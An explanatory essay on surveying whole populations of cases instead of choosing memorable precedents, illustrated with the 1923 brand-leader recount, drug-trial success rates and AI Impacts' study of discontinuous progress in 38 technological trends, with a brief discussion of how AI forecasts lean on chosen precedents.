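# Surveying whole populations of technologies instead of picking precedents

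## Why memorable precedents mislead and what a survey of cases is meant to fix

A survey of cases collects many past examples of something by a stated rule and counts how often a given outcome followed. The usual alternative is to argue by precedent, which means recalling one or two earlier technologies that resemble the new one and reasoning from what happened to them. Much of the debate about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on recurring precedents such as the atomic bomb, electricity and the internet, and the conclusion tends to depend on which one the writer picked. Surveys also involve choices, but these are set out in a written rule that readers can inspect and dispute.

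Marketing research offers an unusually clean comparison of the two methods, because researchers applied both to the same question from the same starting year.

### The leading brands of 1923

In September 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* checked how 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 ranked sixty years later. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reprints the whole list. Nineteen were still first, including Campbell's soup, Gillette razors and Goodyear tires. Four had slipped to second place and Kellogg's corn flakes to third, while Manhattan shirts were still in the top five.

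*First to Market, First to Fail?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that researchers used the figure, along with other evidence, to argue that the first firm into a market gains a lasting advantage. Some authors grew so confident of this that they suggested firms announce products before launch to claim the advantage. Inferring it from the list was already a stretch, since the list ranks market leaders and a leader need not have been first. Kodak, for example, entered the camera business in 1888, almost half a century after the daguerreotype.

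In 2000 the marketing professor Peter Golder published a recount that followed the leaders of all 100 consumer-goods categories in the 1923 database to 1997. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that he found 23% of the 1923 leaders still led and nearly half were still in the top five. It also reports that he attributed the difference from the earlier result to that result's selective focus on mostly food categories.

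The later end date can hardly explain the difference. If the 25 brands had kept losing their leads at the same rate as in their first sixty years, about 71% would still have been first in 1997.

Food explains more of the difference, though probably not all of it. Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later tracked leaders in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*, a summary from the Advertising Research Foundation, reports that leaders in food and household supplies lasted longer than average, while those in clothing and durable goods fell sooner. Yet only 13 of the 25 brands on the 1983 list sell food, drink or sweets. Ten of those 13 were still first in 1983, and so were nine of the other twelve. The non-food brands, which include razors and sewing machines, did about as well as the food brands, which is odd if they were ordinary leaders in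 their markets. If all 19 survivors had still led in 1997, the two totals would leave only about four of the remaining 75 categories with their 1923 leader. Some of the 19 probably lost their lead between 1983 and 1997, so the true number is likely higher, but the 25 still look like a list of brands that a reader in 1983 would recognise.

In the Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder observes that the firms people remember are the ones that led for a long time, and he suggests "memory bias" as the everyday name for this error. People also attach old facts to the wrong firm. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the "World's biggest chain of highway restaurants" and a pioneer of restaurant franchising. Golder and Tellis point out that a modern reader thinks of McDonald's when reading that description.

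The recount did little to change the belief. Thompson (2010), in *Golder's historical method in research in marketing*, analysed the citations to Golder's paper and concluded that later researchers had adopted his method, but that his findings were largely ignored in the relevant literature.

Bronnenberg and Dubé make a serious counterargument that national figures hide a good deal of regional stability. They cite work on 27 categories of packaged goods in which the top two brands' shares in each American region in 2006–2008 closely matched their shares in 1948–1968. That work starts a generation later than Golder's, covers a narrower range of goods and follows only two brands in each category, so it does not vindicate the 1983 figure. But it suggests that the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

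### The vocabulary of counting

A *population* is all the cases a claim is about, whether or not anyone remembers them. For the claim that market leaders last, the population is every market leader, including Fels Naptha laundry soap. The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one case, here the leading brand in one product category. No complete list of market leaders exists, so a researcher needs a *sampling frame*, an actual list from which to draw cases. Golder's frame was the 1923 database, which covers consumer goods and so has no bearing on makers of turbines. An *inclusion rule* is the stated test that decides whether a case enters the survey. "Every category in the database" is such a rule and admits all 100, but it is hard to think of an equally simple rule that would select only the 25.

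A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a defined population, and it means little unless the time period is stated. According to the Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, 95% of leading brands keep their lead from one year to the next, but half lose it over decades. Quoting only the one-year figure makes market leadership look almost permanent.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases against which a forecaster judges a new one. Every case belongs to several. Kodak in 1983 was a leading consumer brand, a maker of durable goods and a technology company, and these classes give different forecasts. Golder puts the expected lead at 11 to 16 years in mature markets, and lower for technology products. A forecaster who studied Kodak's factories, patents and customers would have taken the *inside view*, which works from the details of the case. The *outside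 view* starts from how similar cases fared. On the inside view Kodak, first in 1923 and again in 1983, must have looked very safe. Tuck School of Business now lists it among the fallen giants. One case can't show which view forecasts better, and the outside view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the reference class.

*Survivorship bias* is error that arises because failed or vanished cases are missing from the record. Hudson's *The Prevalence of Longevity Among Leading Brands* is a good example. It examines the 148 brands that appeared at least once between 2001 and 2010 in a yearly ranking of leading global brands by the consulting firm Interbrand, and finds that 64 of them, or 43%, were at least a hundred years old. This need not trouble people who believe that companies decline with age, though Hudson thinks it should, because every brand entered his data by doing well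 in the 2000s. To settle the matter, we would need to know how many brands existed a century earlier, since 64 survivors out of a hundred would mean that old brands are sturdy, while 64 out of ten thousand would mean that almost all of them died.

### How choosing by outcome makes a cause look decisive

Survivorship bias is one form of a wider error, *selection on the outcome*, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. This error undermines claims about causes as well as frequency. Suppose, for example, that a country developed 200 technologies over a century, ten of them leapt far ahead of their previous trend, and a researcher wants to know whether heavy state funding causes such leaps.

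| | Leapt ahead | No leap | Total | Share that leapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy state funding | 8 | 152 | 160 | 5% |
| No heavy state funding | 2 | 38 | 40 | 5% |
| All technologies | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

A researcher who writes detailed histories of the ten leaps will find that eight had state funding, and will very likely conclude that state funding matters a great deal. But eight in ten of all the technologies in the full table had state funding, so it made no difference to the chance of a leap. The researcher could make the same mistake with any other common trait, such as having sceptics in the newspapers, which most of the ten probably did too.

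The error can reverse the direction of an effect. If two of the leaps moved from the first row to the second and the row totals stayed the same, 3.75% of the funded technologies would leap, against 10% of the rest. State funding would then go with a lower rate of leaps, but the researcher with the ten histories would still find it in six of them.

The repair is cheap. In the original table, ten technologies drawn at random from the 190 that never leapt would include about eight with state funding, and the apparent cause would vanish on sight. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tried much the same thing on real research. She took three well-regarded studies in comparative politics and tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome. Each time the conclusion changed. (She chose the three studies herself,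 so the exercise shows that the error can sink respected work and leaves open how often it does.)

Selection bias is a problem even for researchers who have no interest in generalising from their case studies, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, considers why. The article also says that the debate gets bogged down in misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome that a study sets out to explain. This matters in practice because two people who have not agreed on what counts as a leap can't tell whether a set of cases was chosen for having one.

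Single precedents are still useful. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, and a detailed history may show how, but neither can show how often it happens.

### Where arguments about AI lean on chosen cases

The atomic bomb is the standard precedent for the claim that AI will jump suddenly past what came before. It comes to mind because it was sudden, so choosing it as a precedent is selection on the outcome. To judge the claim, we also need to know roughly how many technologies never made such a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the records of 38 technological trends to find out.

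Claims about how fast AI will spread through the economy have precedents on both sides. People who expect it to spread quickly cite the internet or the smartphone, while people who expect it to spread slowly cite electricity in factories, and neither example refutes the other. There are also precedents on both sides of the claim that whoever first builds very capable AI will stay ahead. The 1923 list could be cited for one side and Kodak for the other.

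Memory may also distort the evidence for a fourth claim, that warnings about AI will come to nothing because earlier alarms about technology did. When a warning comes true, people tend to remember the disaster and forget the warning, so a list of famous alarms will probably include too many false ones. Alarms that prompted repairs are also hard to classify. The year-2000 computer bug did little damage, but whether that makes it a false alarm depends on what one thinks the repairs achieved.

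### Define, list, code, count

The remedy has four steps, and Golder's recount serves to illustrate them.

The researcher fixes the population, the unit of analysis and the outcome before looking at results, because the definition of the outcome can greatly change the result. If "lasting leadership" means first place, 23% of the 1923 leaders achieved it by 1997; if it means a place in the top five, nearly half did. On the *Advertising Age* list, the same change of definition raises the share from 76% to 100%.

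The researcher next needs a sampling frame, preferably a list that somebody compiled for another purpose before anyone knew the outcome. The 1923 data qualify because nobody in 1923 could have selected brands for their success in 1997. Interbrand's rankings are unsuitable for studying how long brands last because they were compiled after the outcome was known. The researcher then includes every entry on the list or a random sample of them.

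In the coding step, the researcher records what happened in each case, following written instructions and relying where possible on documents from the time. Golder and Tellis accepted a source only if its author was in a position to know, had no stake in the answer and had a reputation for accuracy, and they looked for a second source to confirm it. Such strict rules were needed because one of the databases they were criticising had asked employees of surviving firms whether their business was a pioneer in its market. It classified 52% of its businesses as pioneers, including direct competitors. Small errors occur even when the record is clear. For example, Bronnenberg and Dubé say that 20 of the 25 brands were still on top in 1983, but the published table has 19.

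Counting the cases gives a fraction, which is reported with the total number of cases and the period covered. Anyone who disagrees with the definitions can change them and count again. The number of cases also determines the margin of error. If Golder's 100 categories are treated as a random sample of consumer markets, which is only roughly true, a survival rate of 23% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 32%. The 76% that marketing researchers had been citing is far outside that range.

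## Choosing the unit, the list and the rules for inclusion

A researcher's choices of unit, sampling frame and inclusion rule can change the answer much more than chance in sampling, which is all a margin of error covers. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated several success rates for new drugs from a single database of trials between 2000 and 2015. When they counted each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, 13.8% of the programmes that began human trials ended in approval. When they counted only each drug's lead disease, roughly its main target, 21.6% did. Both figures are legitimate, but a drug that succeeds against its lead disease and fails against five others adds one success and five failures to the first count and only one success to the second.

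### What counts as one case

Surveys of technology use at least six units, and each hides something.

| Unit | Example of one case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Steam power | Differences between its versions and uses |
| Product category | Safety razors | Industrial processes, and products that never found a market |
| Performance metric | Cotton ginned per worker per day | Progress on anything nobody measured |
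| Event | The launch of a record-breaking ship | The years in which nothing happened |
| Firm | Kodak | Work by governments, universities and hobbyists |
| Technology in one country | Tractors in Kenya | Differences between regions and users within the country |

The CHAT dataset tracks the spread of technologies country by country, so its unit is a technology in a particular country. Events are the most awkward unit, because a list of events doesn't show how many cases there were in which one could have happened.

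Even the boundaries of "a technology" are not fixed, so one survey could count the same machines as a single case and another as half a dozen. In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) asks why the usual lists of world-changing technologies include the steam engine and not the heat engine, which would also cover petrol engines, diesels and turbines. He adds that if "electricity" includes radio, telephony and radar, it is hard to say where it ends and information technology begins.

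The width of the unit matters because a broad technology has more chances to show any given outcome. If a narrow technology has a 5% chance of a sudden jump, a field made up of ten such technologies, all independent, has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of at least one jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for sudden jumps in 50 technologies, some as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. After a commenter raised the issue of width, the list was split into broad and narrow entries. Both groups had the same share of big jumps, 24%, though the broad one had more medium-sized jumps (29% against 10%). Fifty cases are too few to settle the matter, but the effect may be smaller in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

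The number of possible metrics grows even faster. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight measures on which a new cotton gin might show progress, from cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory to the number of injured workers. A gin that doubled daily output but needed twice as many workers would show a large gain in output per day but none in output per worker.

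### Where the list comes from

Patent registers are large, dated and easy to search, but they omit many innovations, and the share they omit varies by industry. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser 2007) uses the catalogues of four world's fairs between 1851 and 1915, which include innovations with and without patents. In 1851, only 11% of the British innovations and 15% of the American ones had a patent. American inventors had patented 40% of their manufacturing machinery but none of their chemicals. Moser attributes this difference to secrecy, since a rival could take a machine apart but could not yet analyse a dye. After the periodic table appeared in 1869, chemicals became easier to copy, and the share of American chemical exhibits with a patent rose to 16% by 1893. In a patent register, this rise would look like an increase in invention even if chemists were inventing no more than before.

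Looking only at the best work does little to fill the gaps in patent records. *Reassessing patent propensity* (Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues, 2013) cites Moser's finding that 84% of the prize-winning exhibits of 1851 had no patent. The paper's own data come from the R&D 100 Awards, a yearly prize for technologically significant products. Techdirt's *Over 90% Of The Most Innovative Products From The Past Few Decades* reports that more than nine in ten of the winners from 1977 to 2004 were unpatented. Fontana and colleagues also describe a survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, in which large American firms patented about 84% of their patentable inventions in industries that valued patents and 66% elsewhere. Mansfield's figures are shares of patentable inventions, while the others are shares of all prize winners. A patent register may be a decent sampling frame for the patentable inventions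 of big companies, but it is a poor one for innovations in general, and databases that use patents to sort technologies into fields have the same gaps.

Trade directories cover firms that were in business when the directory went to press, so a firm that opened and closed between two editions never appears. Statistical yearbooks tend to start counting a product even later, because an official first has to think it worth counting. By then the product has usually succeeded, so the yearbooks leave out its early years, as well as the products that failed.

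One advantage of taking the list from an encyclopedia is that its editors were probably not thinking about the researcher's question. For this reason, *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes its 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, and it judges that 12 of them made a big jump. The paper acknowledges that the editors may have favoured familiar examples and ones from the English-speaking world, and that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. The larger problem is probably that failed technologies seldom get an article.

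Crowd suggestions have the opposite problem, because the people who make them know what the researcher wants. AI Impacts gathered about ninety candidates for sudden progress through Facebook, the question site Quora, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It says that this heavily skewed its cases towards large jumps. A skewed list can still be useful if the direction of the skew is known. AI Impacts (2015) offers its rate as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends, since jumps should be rarer among trends that weren't collected in a search for them.

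### Eight devices and three rules

A hypothetical example can show how much the inclusion rule matters. The population is every new farm device that went on sale in an invented country in the 1950s, and the outcome is whether, within twenty years, the device reached half of the farms that could use it.

| Device | Peak share of farms | Encyclopedia article | Yearly sales figures | Half of farms in 20 years |
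|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cooler | 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electric fence | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potato harvester | 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wind pump | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egg grader | 25% | No | Yes | No |
| Seed coater | 15% | No | No | No |
| Soil steriliser | 4% | No | Yes | No |
| Bird scarer | 1% | No | No | No |

Two of the eight spread quickly, so the true base rate is 25%. A researcher who counts a device as important only if it has an encyclopedia article keeps four and gets 50%. A researcher who requires yearly sales figures keeps five and gets 20%, losing the electric fence because it came from small workshops that nobody surveyed. Including only devices that reached at least 10% of farms leaves six and gives a rate of 33%.

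Minimum adoption is the riskiest of these rules because it is so closely related to the outcome. Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% leaves only the top three devices and gives a rate of 67%. The same rule would be harmless if the question were how long widely used devices take to spread, since that question only concerns devices that caught on.

The effect of requiring data is harder to judge, because the requirement can exclude both successes and failures. AI Impacts left out many of its suggested cases because it had not found relevant figures, and nobody knows how including those cases would have changed the result.

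A fourth common rule, novelty, leaves out improvements to old things. It would exclude Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, who made his fortune from mass-produced wooden furniture. Edgerton wants him in the history of innovation alongside Bill Gates. A survey of novelties will also contain few cases of slow refinement, so it is likely to exaggerate how often progress comes in jumps.

### One case, many classes

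Anyone applying the finished survey to a new case can run into the reference class problem, because the case may belong to several classes with different rates. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both rates can be correct, but a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one he used. Kodak's several classes raised a milder form of this problem.

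Many philosophers regard the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, which defines probability as a rate within a class. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the main rival theories face versions of it as well. People who treat probability as a degree of belief, for example, can escape by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then their theory offers little guidance on what to expect. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "The chance of recovery, given that he is English" and "the chance of recovery, given that he is consumptive" are different quantities and do not conflict. He concedes that Smith still has to decide which of them to act on.

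In the drug data, a new cancer drug aimed at its lead disease belongs to four classes with different approval rates: all programmes (13.8%), all cancer programmes (3.4%), all lead-disease programmes (21.6%) and all lead-disease cancer programmes (11.4%).

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that is the last class, the 3,107 lead-disease cancer programmes, which seems sensible. The choice is harder if the trials also select patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a gene mutation. Wong and colleagues found that trials which did this had an overall success rate of 10.3%, against 5.5% for trials without biomarkers. Biomarker trials overlap with lead-disease cancer programmes, but neither class contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule does not choose between them. It would be better to use only the cases that belong to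 both, provided that enough remain. The standard error of a rate p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 11.4%, that is about 0.6 percentage points with 3,107 cases and almost 6 points with thirty.

Similarity weighting avoids the sharp boundary. Every past case counts, but those more like the new one count for more, and the estimate is the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all cases. The difficulty is deciding what makes cases similar. Suppose a milking robot now goes on sale in the invented country. If the three devices for keeping animals or storing their produce (milk cooler, electric fence and egg grader) get a weight of three and the rest get a weight of one, the estimate is 6/14, or 43%. If the extra weight goes instead to machines that handle produce or seed mechanically (potato harvester, egg grader and seed coater), the same records give an estimate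 of 2/14, or 14%.

Averaging over classes still involves a judgement, because the result depends on which classes are included. The four drug rates average 12.6%, which happens to be close to the rate for the narrowest class, but without the class of all lead-disease programmes the average is 9.5%. The classes also overlap, so a lead-disease cancer drug counts in all four and a heart drug in only one or two. Averaging makes more sense when the narrow class has few cases and the broader rate can stabilise its estimate, but with 3,107 programmes the estimate needs little stabilising.

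Of the three, the narrowest class with enough data seems the best starting point, with the rates for neighbouring classes reported beside it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A drug company can test its choice of class on thousands of past programmes, but someone forecasting a single technology can't. For AI, people also dispute whether any class fits.

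### A list that includes the failures

Drug-trial registries are unusual because sponsors have to enter their trials whether or not the trials succeed. Before 2007, organisations tended to report only the successful ones. Wong and colleagues explain that an American law passed that year required registration on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, and that major medical journals also made advance registration a condition of publication. However, according to Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials with results posted* (2025), registration is mandatory only for trials in the United States and for treatments whose sponsors seek approval there, and is voluntary for others.

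Late registration is another weakness, because a sponsor who waits until a trial has begun may see that it is going badly and never register it. In *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis*, trials registered in advance had about twice the odds of failing (odds ratio 2.17), as one would expect if sponsors who waited left some failed trials unregistered. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other features of the trials, so it is weak evidence.

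Even a good registry leaves the researcher with work to do, since many failed programmes simply go quiet. Wong and colleagues treated a programme as dead if nothing followed within 360 days of its first phase of trials, 540 days of its second or 900 days of its third. They also filled gaps: if a drug had records for the first and third phases, they assumed that it had passed the second. Following whole programmes in this way gave the 13.8%. The older method, which takes the pass rate for each phase from observed transitions and multiplies the three, gave 6.9% on the same data. (The phase rates in their table actually multiply to 8.7%, which is still far lower.)

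Other counts vary too. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 60 published failure rates for periods between 1963 and 2017. The average was lowest in the 1980s, at 79.5%, and highest in the 2010s, at 90.8%. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and high failure rates help their case, but they registered their protocol in advance and took the rates from other people's studies. The failure rate was 89% in a study of ten American and European firms for 1991–2000, but 81% in a study of the ten largest American firms by sales for 1989–2002. The periods mostly overlap, and Filipova and colleagues attribute the gap to the different data sources.

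Changes in the mix of cases can also change the overall rate over time. MedPath's *Biopharma clinical success rates drop to 6.7% amid evolving R&D landscape* reports a fall from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% in 2024, and Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* notes that a growing share of programmes target cancer, where the chance of approval is 4.7%. In Wong and colleagues' older data, cancer made up 42% of programmes, and the rate without it was 20.9%. If cancer's share had risen to 60% and nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have fallen from about 13.5% to 10.4% without any disease becoming harder to treat.

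A register of attempted technologies would have to copy the useful parts of this system. It would need to define when an idea becomes an attempt, such as at the first outside funding, and list each project from then on, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would have to state what the technology should do and by when, or its backers could later describe a failure as a change of plan. The register would also need a rule for projects that stop reporting. The hardest part would be getting people to sign up. Drug companies register because they need approval and publication, but nobody needs a regulator's permission to launch a new kind of bicycle, and inventors who rely on secrecy, like the chemists at Moser's fairs, would stay off a voluntary list.

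### What people used

Even a perfect register of attempts would meet only half of Edgerton's objection to the usual lists of technologies. He complains that standard timelines date everything by invention or first use (flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, the internet in 1965) and ignore what people went on using. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, when it was most famous for steam power. Since the late 1960s the world has made many more bicycles than cars each year. A list based on use would include corrugated iron, cement, the condom and the horse. It would also cover the history of technology in poor countries, which a list of inventions mostly leaves out.

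He also wants histories of invention to cover everything people invented at a given time, including the majority that failed. No single list can serve both purposes. A list of technologies in use leaves out the failures, so it can't show how likely a new technology is to succeed. A list of attempts consists mostly of things that hardly anyone ever used. A list of approved drugs falls somewhere between the two. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 and found that only 49% ever made a list of the 3,000 top sellers. Defining success by sales instead of approval would therefore roughly halve the success rate for that group, but it would also count some drugs for rare diseases as failures even though they matter a great deal to a few patients.

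Wide use is also a poor test of importance. Edgerton observes that paper-clips are everywhere because they are slightly better than pins and staples, and that offices could manage without them. Economic historians measure a technology's importance by comparing it with the best alternative. Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and wagons and estimated that railways had raised output in 1890 by less than 5%, so without them the economy would have reached the same level a year or two later. Edgerton knew of no equally detailed assessment of the car, civil aviation or electrification, which appear on almost every list of important inventions.

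## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends

In August 2015, AI Impacts knew of only two good examples of abrupt technological progress, nuclear explosives and high-temperature superconductors. *Introducing research bounties* (Katja Grace, 2015) offered members of the public $50 to $500 for each additional example, with about $500 for one as good as nuclear weapons. Ideally, a jump would represent more than twenty times normal annual progress and take less than a year.

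The results appear in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. It covers 21 case studies, such as ship size and cotton gins, which contain 38 trends in total. Each trend is the record of one metric over time. The case study on tall structures, for example, has four trends, because the tallest building and the tallest structure of any kind have separate records.

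### Turning a record into a number of years

AI Impacts calls a jump a *discontinuity* and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. For each data point, a researcher decided whether earlier progress had been linear (the same amount every year) or exponential (the same percentage every year), and how far back the trend went. The researcher then calculated how many years the new result would have taken at the old rate, and subtracted the years that had passed.

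In AI Impacts' example, a trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800.

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress

100 − 5 = a discontinuity of 95 years

The subtraction matters because progress sometimes stalls and then catches up. If a century without progress is followed by a century's worth of progress all at once, the discontinuity is zero. The result also depends on the choice of curve. If the researcher had treated the same trend as exponential, growing by a third of a percent a year, the jump to 800 would have been about 81 years.

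AI Impacts calls discontinuities worth 10 to 100 years of progress *moderate* and longer ones *large*. These labels can mislead, because a small improvement counts as many years of progress in a field that has barely improved. The Washington Monument was about 6% taller than the previous record holder when it was finished in 1884, and it counts as more than a century of progress. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, raised the airspeed record by 38% in 1956 but counts as only 19 years, because aircraft had already been getting steadily faster.

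A researcher judged whether each of the survey's 88 discontinuities was a clear break from an established trend. Only 20 passed, and AI Impacts calls these *robust*. The Fairey Delta 2 passed and the Washington Monument failed, which seems right, but the researcher had no formula for deciding.

### Ten events and several rates

The 88 discontinuities of ten years or more came from 63 events, since one event can set records in several trends. Ten events produced robust jumps of at least a century.

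| Event | Year | Metric | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads | 350 |
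| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These ten events account for 14 discontinuities in 12 trends. The pyramid alone set records in three of the four height trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, considers the number of events the more interesting absolute figure, because anyone can raise the number of discontinuities by defining more metrics that closely resemble one another. The number of discontinuities is more meaningful as a fraction of the trends examined.

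AI Impacts reports several such fractions, and they are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Trends with any discontinuity of ten years or more (20 of 38) | Did this trend ever jump at all? |
| 32% | Trends with a large, robust one (12 of 38) | Did it ever make a big, clear jump? |
| 1.4% | New data points that were large, robust jumps | When a new result comes in, how likely is it to be a big jump? |
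| 0.1% | Large, robust jumps per trend per year | How likely is one next year? |
| 14% | Share of a trend's total progress that came in large, robust jumps | How likely is a given level of performance to arrive in one? |

The 32% refers to the whole period for which AI Impacts had data, and that period varies by trend. The chess trend runs from 1984 to 2018, while the height trends go back to about 10,000 BC and so had far more time in which to jump.

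A yearly rate allows for this, but its value depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has a single jump in 10,000. Their separate rates are 1% and 0.01%, which average about 0.5%. Pooling them gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02%. AI Impacts' 0.1% is an average of separate rates. AI Impacts also gives a pooled rate of discontinuities, which happens to be about 0.02% as well, and warns that thousands of years of poor early data strongly affect it. If the chance were 0.1% every year, a trend would have about a 10% chance of at least one large, robust jump in a century.

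The 14% is so much higher because a jump takes very little time but accounts for a lot of progress. It's probably the most relevant of these figures for someone concerned about one particular threshold, such as AI that can do research as well as people, because it concerns how a level of performance is reached, regardless of when. Grace made the same distinction in a podcast episode, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), pointing out that a jump at one particular level is much less likely than a jump somewhere in a technology's history.

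The share with at least one large, robust jump also depends on whether trends or case studies are counted. It is 32% of trends but 43% of case studies (nine of 21). Three of those nine case studies concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and treating them as one would give seven out of 19, or 37%.

### Explosives, an aeroplane and an enormous ship

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump. The metric is relative effectiveness, the amount of TNT needed to match a given weight of explosive. It rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the bombs of 1945.

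If the earlier trend in explosives is treated as exponential, with improvement of about 0.11% a year, the jump to nuclear weapons equals about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the trend is treated as linear, the jump equals about 3.8 million years. The bomb stands out on either curve, but it can look ordinary when measured by explosive power per dollar. It is not clear that early nuclear weapons did better than conventional ones on that metric, though AI Impacts describes its evidence on cost as weak.

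Grace lists several features that may have contributed to the jump. Fission drew on a form of energy that no explosive had used before, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was a threshold to cross. By the time physicists realised that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One case can't show which of these features mattered most.

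The first non-stop transatlantic flight has a different explanation. The fastest liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841 and averaged 26 knots by 1909. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber at about 106 knots. At the liners' rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken some 361 years. Subtracting the ten years since 1909 puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend.

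However, aircraft did not suddenly get faster in 1919. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner six years later. If it could have flown 1,600 miles, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a sudden jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it did not affect the transatlantic speed record. Aeroplanes then got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, and when they could fly far enough to cross the ocean, all the gains in speed showed up at once.

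The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could plausibly have forecast the jump. A discontinuity in one metric can therefore be the predictable result of steady progress in another.

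The *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve fitted to earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because AI Impacts had no long record for ships of all kinds. By an old measure of cargo capacity, the navy's largest warship grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, six times as much, which put it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend.

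The warships had been growing faster and faster, and their sizes fit a hyperbola well, a curve that steepens until it becomes infinite at a definite date, here about 1869. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by capacity, or 13 by weight. No ship launched in 1858 could have been much earlier than that, because by 1869 the curve allows for ships of any size. The hyperbola was also a terrible forecast, since nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899.

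Nuño Sempere's independent investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, measures the ship's lead without fitting a curve, by counting the 41 years until another passenger ship exceeded its length. This is perhaps the most sensible of the three answers, though it can be known only in hindsight. Sempere had the same trouble with curves when he studied the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if every hour saved counts equally, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time does.

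The *Great Eastern* was ahead of the trend, but its holds were never full, and its owners sold it after years of losses. It later helped bring about another of the ten events by laying the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

### Famous inventions that hardly show

Neither penicillin nor Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced a robust jump in any metric that AI Impacts examined, though most people would call both inventions revolutionary.

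For penicillin, AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. American deaths from the disease show no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1916 and 2015, and they fell most steeply slightly before penicillin was in wide use. The previous drug was already good enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin may not have been much more effective for patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people came for treatment. AI Impacts found no existing data series that would measure this improvement.

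Whitney's gin of 1793 counts as a jump of 10 to 25 years of progress in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are too sparse for this finding to be robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have made jumps of over a thousand years each, most likely because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. Cotton production in the United States was already rising rapidly before Whitney's gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years after it.

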